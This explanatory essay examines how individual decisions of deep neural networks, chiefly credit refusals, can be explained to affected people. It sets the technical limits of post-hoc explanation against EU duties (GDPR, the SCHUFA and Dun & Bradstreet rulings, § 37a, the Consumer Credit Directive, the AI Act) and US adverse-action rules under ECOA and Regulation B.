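# Explaining individual decisions of deep neural networks to the people they affect: training randomness, entangled features and the legal duty to explain

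## What it means to explain one decision of a neural network

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the decision rule from past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. A deep neural network is one form such a rule can take, and it is usually far too large for anyone to read. When an institution uses a network in deciding to refuse someone, laws in Europe and the United States often entitle the affected person to some account of the decision. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide such accounts. How well it can do so depends on what the network computes and on what counts as an explanation.

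### From inputs to a decision

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs, called input features, are numbers that describe the applicant, such as income, debt and years in the current job. These numbers pass through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple fixed rule to the total (a common one replaces negative totals with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers, and a network with more than one of them counts as deep (Müller, 2025, *Deep opacity in AI*).

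Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the network's first scores are worthless. Engineers then feed in the records of past borrowers, a small batch at a time, and compare each score with what the borrower went on to do. Suppose one borrower repaid, which counts as 1, and the network gave her 0.40. A common measure of error, which *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) uses to introduce the subject to lawyers, is the square of the gap, here 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce that error, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. If the same borrower now scores 0.45, the error has fallen to about 0.30. After thousands of such steps the scores fit the past cases well, and the engineers freeze the weights. The result depends partly on chance, because the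 starting weights are random and the order of the batches usually is too. Training adjusts the weights only to improve predictions. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), this makes ordinary networks hard to explain, because standard training creates no set of variables that both drive the prediction and could serve in an explanation.

The bank cannot observe whether the applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from her features. It turns this score into a decision by approving her only if the score clears a threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, stress that the threshold is the bank's own choice about risk. A higher threshold turns away more people who would have repaid, while a lower one lets in more who will default, and training the network does not determine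 which mistake is worse.

A toy lender makes the steps concrete. Its model, model A, has two inputs, both in thousands of euros:

score = 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.3

The bank approves loans for scores of 0.5 or higher. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.40, so the bank refuses her. Someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 scores 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60 and would get the loan. We compare the applicant with this second person, called the reference.

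Model A is only a simple stand-in for a neural network. It has three fixed numbers, where a network has thousands or billions, and it is linear, so another thousand euros of debt lowers the output by 0.02 for every applicant. In a network, the effect of added debt can differ between applicants. For example, a neuron might subtract four times the debt from the income and output zero if the result is negative. For the reference person it outputs 40 − 20 = 20, and another thousand euros of debt would reduce that to 16. For the applicant the result is 30 − 40 = −10, so the neuron outputs zero, and it would still output zero with another thousand euros of debt.

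This is why researchers distinguish global explanations, which describe a model as a whole, from local ones. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for a single decision about one person. Model A's formula is both a global and a local explanation, but with a network, "debt lowers the score" can be true for applicants in general and false for the person asking.

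### What the applicant may be asking

Suppose she asks the bank why she was refused. She may want to know why this model gave her a score of 0.40. With model A, the bank can answer that completely by arithmetic. Putting her income and debt through the formula gives a score 0.20 below the reference person's and 0.10 below the approval threshold.

But she may still wonder why the bank uses a model that gives a thousand euros of debt twice the weight of a thousand euros of income. The formula doesn't include the reason. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that finding it requires looking at how people developed the model, including the options they considered and rejected and the constraints they worked under. They also distinguish two complaints that are often confused. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many and too intertwined to follow,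 and nonintuitive when its rules can be followed but don't make sense to people. In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a 2017 post on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives an example of a nonintuitive rule, in which a lender counts the colour of applicants' socks because sound studies show that it is correlated with default. Even if the lender disclosed everything about this rule, the customer would still feel that she had heard no explanation.

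Or she may be asking whether the bank was right to refuse her. Müller thinks this is usually what people mean when they ask. People who hear that a system has rejected their credit card application want reasons that would justify the rejection, which a list of causes does not give them. The causes of a human decision can also differ from its justification. In the discussion under the Princeton CITP post, Felten imagines a judge whose ruling is partly caused by a sore knee. The judge gives a legal justification and believes it, but does not mention the knee. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts the same distinction from work by Tajouri and colleagues, defining an explanation as a description of how a decision came about and a justification as the reasons that make it acceptable.

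For a loan, much of the justification lies outside the model, in whether the bank's records are right, whether the threshold is defensible and whether the law allows the bank to use the feature. Justifying a decision also often takes different evidence from explaining it. A bank can measure a model's error rate on past borrowers without understanding how the model works, and that may go some way towards justifying its use, but the applicant can learn almost nothing about her own 0.40 from the error rate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the general point that what justifies deploying a model for a whole population can be very different from what one person needs to understand a decision and do something about it.

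What she wants to do with the answer also matters. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed three influential aims for explanations: to help the person understand why the decision was made, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get a different result next time. The last is now called recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation more sharply. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and looks for a way to change her situation, while someone contesting it thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence.

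The same sentence can serve either purpose, and its wording doesn't show which one applies. "With a debt of 5 you would have been approved" is true of the applicant, since 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50. If she owes 10,000 euros, it is advice to pay off half. If she owes 5,000 and the bank's file has the wrong figure, it is evidence that the bank should reverse its decision today.

People who contest a decision can also use information that hardly counts as an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of the model's own uncertainty. Knowing that a score was a close call does not reveal the reasons for it, but it helps a person argue that someone should overturn the result. Contestation also involves a conflict of interest that recourse mostly lacks. A customer who contests a refusal as discriminatory has interests opposed to the bank's, and the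 bank normally produces the explanation.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

The bank could respond to the question about the score by handing over the whole network. Anyone with the file can see every weight, and a computer can print each multiplication that led to the applicant's score. Felten observes that in this respect an algorithm is more knowable than a brain.

A small network with twenty inputs and two hidden layers of a hundred neurons each has 12,301 weights and constants, and scoring one applicant takes 12,100 multiplications. A printout of the weights and constants would be accurate and complete, but useless to the applicant and not much better for an expert. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a multilayer network. They suggested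 that an adequate explanation should at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that one could tell, for example, which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority.

Selbst and Barocas take a deliberately minimal test of understanding from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. The test is whether a person can run the model in her head and say what would come out if the inputs were different. Anyone can do this with model A, but nobody can do it with the 12,301 numbers in the printout, although each step is school arithmetic.

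An explanation should also be relevant to the person who receives it. A Cardiff University post, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), gives as an example of a bad explanation the statement that neuron 164 sent a signal to neuron 167, which eventually led to the choice of another candidate. The statement may be true, but the candidate can do nothing with it. According to the post, a good explanation is truthful and identifies the point at which a change in the input would have changed the outcome, and it may leave out nearly everything else. Engineers use Newtonian physics to explain why an overloaded bridge will collapse, and nobody thinks their explanations are false because they ignore later physics. Leaving out a detail is a fault only when including it would have changed which factor the explanation picks out, and with a neural network it is hard to know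 when that has happened.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An institution that wants something better than a printout can use a model simple enough to read, such as model A or a short decision tree, where an ordinary person can see what each input contributes. Or it can keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate technique produces after training. Some of these techniques assign each input a share of the score, and others search for a change that would have reversed the decision.

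Babic and Cohen describe post-hoc explanation with three functions: the real relation between people's circumstances and their repayment, which nobody knows; the network, which approximates that relation; and a simple explanatory model, which approximates the network. The explanation is therefore about the network, not about borrowers. It cannot match the network everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the network and the opaque network would be unnecessary. Their main target is LIME, a technique that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one applicant. Their description suits LIME well but is less suited to a plain what-if query, in which someone changes an input, runs the real network again and reports the new score.

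A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. For example, the bank's letter might cite the applicant's short employment history as the reason for its decision. She has changed jobs twice, so she would find this believable, as would most loan officers, but Model A has no input for employment. The explanation is plausible (it convinces people) but not faithful (it does not reflect what the model computed). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing these properties, and thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

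Researchers also cannot establish faithfulness by asking users or by checking whether an explanation helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third property, to be measured separately from the other two.

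Jacovi and Goldberg hold readable models to the same standard, arguing that the claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be checked. They also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, because an explanation shorter than the model must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input.

### The sceptical argument

Some critics conclude that explanations of deep networks cannot do what the law wants from them. Put together in its strongest form, the case runs:

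1. A duty to explain asks for the reason why the institution reached its decision.
2. What a network does with this person depends partly on chance in training. Another run, with different random choices, could yield an equally accurate network that approves her.
3. The network's features are entangled. Its inputs rise and fall together or act jointly, and inside it a single neuron takes part in representing several things at once, so no part of the network corresponds to a reason.
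4. Post-hoc techniques describe the network's behaviour and do not recover reasons.

Therefore no institution that decides with a deep network can meet the duty.

Babic and Cohen come closest to this in print. They call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because they often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision, and they would rather have lawmakers face the possible loss of accuracy that comes with interpretable models. The bioethicist Peter Douglas goes further in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), arguing that a right to explanation is feasible only where the model is interpretable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) states the fourth premise bluntly, saying that anyone who challenges the output of LIME, or of the similar technique SHAP, is challenging an approximation that a different system built, not the model itself.

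The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "reason", a word used in three of its four premises. If a reason is a justification, the argument counts against readable models as well as networks, since anyone can read model A's formula and nothing in it shows that debt ought to count double. If a reason is whatever in the calculation made the difference to this applicant, it is less obvious that training randomness and entangled features prevent us from finding it. Once the engineers have frozen the weights, the network gives her the same score every time, and anyone with access can change an input and see whether the score changes.

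## What European law says must be explained

European Union law contains several duties to explain. Depending on the text, the affected person can ask about her data, the "logic" of a calculation, the role a system played or the main elements of a decision. In lending, some duties fall on the lender and others on the company that sold it the credit score. None of them is worded quite as a duty to give the reason for a decision, which is the reading of the law that the sceptical argument starts from.

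### The data protection rules

The oldest duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

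Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who asks to learn whether the controller (the organisation that determines why and how it uses her data) makes such decisions about her, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to explanation, because the regulation mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which is not binding. Some thought a general description of the system was enough, while others thought information was meaningful only if it helped the person contest her own result.

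Many cases depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated. Article 22 applies if the toy bank's computer refuses the applicant because of her 0.40 and nobody opens the file, but normally not if a loan officer studies the file and makes his own decision. It is harder to say whether it applies when an employee approves whatever the system proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar situation in April 2023, after Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had been involved, but the court thought their contribution was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

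### When a score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. The largest in Germany is SCHUFA, a private company with data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). For a long time, customers who were refused credit could not get an explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), describes how the bank referred customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

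The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what EU law means, closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). According to Heuking (2026), the court ruled that an agency that automatically generates a probability value can itself be making an automated decision under Article 22 if that value is decisive for what a third party then does, such as whether a bank grants a loan. Without this rule, the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it, and the agency would not have to explain it because it had formally decided nothing.

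Suppose an agency runs model A and sends the toy bank the applicant's score of 0.40, and the bank rejects nearly everyone below 0.5. The agency has then made the decision for the purposes of Article 22 and owes her the information under Article 15(1)(h). If the bank instead treats the score as one factor among several and often departs from it, the agency has not made the decision and does not owe her that information under Article 15(1)(h).

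She also has to show which of these happened, though she cannot see how the bank made its decision. Some German courts were strict about this. In a decision published as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court accepted the new rule but held that a mere possibility or abstract risk that the score had influenced the lender was not enough.

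### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the information she obtained from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she was a good credit risk. An Austrian court found in a final decision that the company had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor sufficient reasons why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision was unsure exactly what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

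According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her personal data were used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The press release's headline states that the person "is entitled to an explanation". The ruling ended the old dispute over whether this right exists for automated decisions.

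In the paragraph quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the court asks for relevant information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The company therefore cannot meet its duty by sending the customer its algorithm or, as the Data Protection Hub notes in its summary of the ruling, by describing every step of the calculation. For a neural network, neither a printout of the weights nor a list of every multiplication would be enough. The court added that complexity does not release the controller from the duty, so a bank that chooses a network nobody can interpret must still give people an intelligible explanation.

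The judges also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is the basic idea of a counterfactual explanation. For the toy applicant, a letter might read: "We used your income of 30,000 euros and your debt of 10,000 euros. With the same income and a debt of 5,000 euros, or the same debt and an income of 40,000 euros, we would have approved the loan." Either change would bring her score to exactly 0.50. The letter doesn't give the formula or state that debt counts double, though a careful reader could work out the latter.

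The court said only that such information *could* be appropriate, and an explanation must still meet the general standard. That standard covers the procedure "actually" applied, so the letter imagined earlier, which gave a short employment history as the reason although model A never receives that information, would breach it even if it satisfied the applicant. European law therefore comes close to requiring faithful explanations, but how faithful they must be remains open. If the bank changes the applicant's debt and runs its real model again, the result is a fact about the procedure it applied. The coefficients of a second, simpler model are less closely linked to that procedure, and a court would want to know how well the two models agree.

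Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The court did not deny that a scoring method can be a trade secret, but it did not let the company decide for itself what to withhold. A controller that believes the explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done.

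### SCHUFA wins, and has to explain more

German courts had long been more favourable to credit agencies. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, accepted that the weighting of the input data was a trade secret, and SCHUFA continued to refuse to disclose it under the GDPR. By 2026 this position was hard to defend. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) argued in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that agencies must explain which data influence a score and how, and cannot make blanket appeals to business secrets.

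On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases on the subject (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). News coverage that day presented the decisions as a defeat for the consumers. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported in its headline that the court had overturned the lower courts' judgments, and SCHUFA celebrated in a press release. The written reasons are less favourable to the company. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) examines all four judgments, whose legal reasoning is almost identical.

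In 2023 each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA with the data it held, the scores it had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year and length of credit history. But the claimants did not know how much each type counted relative to the others. The Higher Regional Court of Dresden largely sided with them in October 2025. The federal judges set aside the parts of its judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive for a refusal, and the claimants must reword two requests that the federal judges found too vague.

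When a score was decisive, though, the court's reasoning favours the claimants. According to Rijo, SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another, and it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. Instead, courts should presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came immediately after SCHUFA transmitted the score. Hubrig compares this presumption to lightning and thunder. It means the customer no longer needs an internal memo from the bank to prove that the score led to the refusal.

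People who have not been refused anything get less explanation. SCHUFA calculates a "base score" that it gives only to consumers themselves, and the judges doubted whether the GDPR's duty to explain covers it. Hubrig objects that the court has reduced a right of informational self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards, since a citizen who only wants to know what the machine calculates gets no deeper account. The objection is fair as policy, but the court's position is easier to defend as a reading of Articles 15 and 22, because the Court of Justice had tied the right to an explanation to a decision, and there is no decision if no lender has used the score.

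The four judgments do not show how a court would treat a deep network. According to Rijo, the court described SCHUFA's method as a statistical procedure that compares a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The judgments also concern letters from 2023, and SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026. For a method like model A, the weighing of data types can be explained by saying that debt counts double, but a network may not allow such a simple explanation. The neuron described earlier gives debt four times the weight of income for the reference person but gives neither debt nor income any weight for the applicant, so no single account of the weighing is true for both people.

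### Consumer credit since November 2026

Lenders have been under a further duty since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) applies when the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment need not be solely automated, so the duty applies even when a loan officer takes part. The consumer can require human intervention from the lender, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also state her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

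Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply the new rules a year later, according to Parlament Österreich's summary of the Austrian draft. Germany missed the first deadline. Its parliament passed the law on 17 April 2026, according to Omlor (2026), in *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*, and the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it on 18 May as the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Among other things, the law requires lenders to tell borrowers clearly when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer.

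The German legislature used the same law to insert a new section on scoring, § 37a, into the Federal Data Protection Act. It is the most specific of all these texts. In the version that the legal affairs committee recommended, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), anyone who produces such a score has to tell the person on request:

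- which of her personal data and which criteria went into the score;
- how categories of criteria, and the individual criteria with the strongest influence on the score, weigh against one another;
- how much the particular score can tell anyone (its *Aussagekraft*);
- which scores the producer has created and who received them.

The answer must be precise, intelligible and in plain language, and the producer must keep the necessary information for a year. The section also bans some inputs, including age, sex, name, address, data from social networks and payments into and out of bank accounts. The producer must be able to show by a recognised statistical method that the remaining inputs are relevant to the behaviour being predicted. This requires a justification for using those inputs, which no explanation of an individual score could provide.

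The wording of § 37a does not make the right to information depend on a refusal. The section covers scores created to decide on a contract and credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. A cautious customer may therefore now be able to get information under the German statute that the Federal Court of Justice declined to give her under the GDPR. The section binds whoever creates the score, so it also applies to the toy bank if the bank runs model A itself. The bank would then have to disclose that debt counts double, which the counterfactual letter left out.

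This German rule builds on the existing Article 22, which lets national law authorise automated decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting that article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. These changes would make it easier to automate decisions, but the right to meaningful information about the logic would remain, because it comes from Article 15. The Commission's parallel proposal on AI has since become law without changing the GDPR.

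### The AI Act, and a right without a clear starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions a human makes with a system's help. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act. That list includes most systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

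Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to what the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give a refused borrower. It would help most in a case like that of a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading a system's ranking. The recruiter's involvement may take the applicant's case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover job applications.

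The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which the Act was originally to apply in general. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed part of the Act. The Act's new Article 113 moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and which the amending regulation does not mention.

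Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, Article 6(2) in Section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply until December 2027. One can argue that the right applies anyway, because the existing list in Annex III is enough to identify the systems. The reasons for the delay support this reading. Recital 40 of the amending regulation cites missing technical standards and national authorities, which a company needs to get a system through a conformity assessment but not to tell a job applicant what role the system played. Lawmakers could also easily have postponed Article 86, but they did not. The contrary argument is that no system is legally high-risk until the provision that classifies it applies.

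The amended Article 111(2) makes this dispute less important in practice than it looks. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that came onto the market or into service before the date of application of Chapter III, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers the whole AI Act except its list of prohibited practices. A job applicant ranked by a system that an employer uses today therefore seems to have no claim, because Article 111(2) exempts the employer if the system already counts as high-risk, and Article 86 does not apply if it doesn't. A court could still decide otherwise, since parts of Chapter III have different starting dates and Article 111(2) refers only to "the date".

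The exemption will also last well beyond December 2027. Recital 39 ties it to the date of the first unit of a given type and model, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling the unchanged system in 2029, and an employer that buys it then is still exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the age of the system. For private companies, much will depend on what counts as a significant change of design. Recital 39 does not address whether retraining the same network on newer data is such a change, although retraining can change individual decisions.

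### What the texts ask for

Together, these rules impose at least seven separate requirements, which differ in how much anyone needs to know about the model to meet them.

| What the person can ask for | Source of the duty | Does it require an account of the model's inner workings? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data went into the decision | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet Austria; § 37a in Germany | No. A record of the inputs is enough. |
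| How the decision-maker used those data | Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Partly. It requires true information about how the result depended on her data, which tests on the real model may supply. |
| How types of data or criteria weighed against one another | The German judgments of October 2026; § 37a | This comes closest. In a linear model one can read off the weights, while in a network someone has to define and measure them. |
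| The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effects on the decision | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Partly. The effects may be clear from the bank's procedure, but the logic involves the model. |
| The role of the system in the procedure | AI Act, Article 86 | No. This concerns how the organisation works, for example whether staff can depart from the score. |
| The main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Partly. They may include the threshold and a loan officer's own considerations as well as what drove the score. |
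| A way to challenge the decision before a human being | GDPR Article 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); § 37a | No, although she can hardly use it well without some of the information above. |

None of these texts requires the bank to describe what individual neurons do, or entitles the applicant to be told how a second training run, with different random choices, would have scored her. Whether a bank can meet the requirements in the middle of the table with a deep network depends on how well the available techniques measure a model's dependence on its inputs.

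## What American and British law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. In 1976, long before lenders used neural networks, Congress amended it to require them to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress and the courts expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less. They also expected consumers who knew the reasons to improve their credit standing or correct a lender's mistake, which are now called recourse and contestation.

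### The adverse action notice

A creditor has this duty whenever it takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Once an application is complete, the creditor has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, and it must either give the reasons or tell her how to get them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, the creditor cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score, so the toy bank could not simply write that 0.40 is less than 0.5.

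Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty doesn't depend on how far the lender has automated its decisions. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If the computer's score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and if the applicant passed that stage but a loan officer refused her, they must be factors the officer actually reviewed.

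The lender also cannot refer the applicant to a credit agency for the reasons, as German banks used to do. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The commentary is explicit that this disclosure does not replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

No rule fixes the number of reasons, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the usual limit. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can just say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But the creditor must name the real factor, even if its connection with repayment is obscure. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". The lender in Felten's example could therefore satisfy this part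 of the rule by writing "colour of socks".

### One refusal, two lawful first reasons

Traditional credit scoring uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. To pick the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The commentary describes two such averages, one for all applicants and one for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

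Suppose an American lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 70, and an applicant earns 45 points.

| | Income | Debt | Length of credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 20 | 30 | 85 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 15 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark | 32 | 22 | 18 | 72 |
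| Her shortfall against those who just passed | 12 | 7 | 8 | 27 |

Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall is in length of credit history. But people who only just pass tend to have short histories too, so compared with them her largest shortfall is in income. The commentary permits both methods, so a lender that gives one reason can write "length of credit history" or "income" for the same applicant and scorecard, depending on the method it uses.

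The choice of method matters little with only three factors, since the lender could list them all, and even a list of two would contain income and history in either case. But if there are fifteen factors and the notice has room for four, the method can determine which factors the notice mentions.

She could not tell from either first reason what would have got her the loan. If her income had earned the 32 points typical of people who just passed, her total would have been 57. If her credit history had instead earned the average for all applicants, her total would have been 65. She would still have failed in either case, so she would be wrong to read the notice as advice about the one thing to fix.

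Neither American nor European law requires a lender to give *the* reason for a decision, although the sceptical argument assumes that a duty to explain does. American law uses the word "reason", but in practice it sets a convention for choosing a few factors, and two lenders can follow it correctly and write different letters about the same decision. European law instead requires an explanation to be intelligible, and the single word "income" would probably fail that standard. The American convention has a practical advantage, because a lender with a scorecard can check its choice of reasons by subtraction, while a European lender has no similar calculation to show that its letter is intelligible enough.

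The convention is harder to apply to a neural network, because both of the commentary's methods start from the points that each factor earned, and a network assigns no such points. In the earlier example of a neuron, the effect of debt depended on income, so debt had no separate score that the lender could average. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, and a lender might use a technique such as SHAP to produce a number for each factor. But without points for each factor, the lender has no benchmark for showing that the results are similar. Even on an ordinary scorecard, the two benchmark methods can give different results.

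### What the CFPB wrote about complex algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law makes no exception for lenders whose models are too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own method is no defence. The Court of Justice later took a similar view of complexity in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

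In a footnote, the bureau observed that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. This is close to the sceptical argument's fourth premise but weaker, because on the bureau's reading a lender may use an approximation if it can show that it is accurate.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices when its items do not accurately and specifically identify the reasons for the decision. A lender using AI could otherwise be tempted to tick whichever item came closest to the true reason.

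The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and says in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. This slightly overstates the case, because the bureau did complain that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, although its examples concerned other subjects and not these two circulars.

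The circulars mostly applied rules that still bind lenders after the withdrawal. The commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A comment in Regulation B's appendix, which the 2022 circular quoted, also bars lenders from ticking the closest item on the checklist when it is not the factor they used. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's explicit warning about black-box models and post-hoc explanations, and lenders now have less reason to expect the bureau to act on it.

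Two final rules changed Regulation B in 2026 (KPMG, 2026). One narrows the collection of data on small-business lending. The other took effect on 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it removes liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither rule changes the adverse action notice, so in December 2026 lenders still have to state their principal reasons, and the commentary still offers both methods of choosing them.

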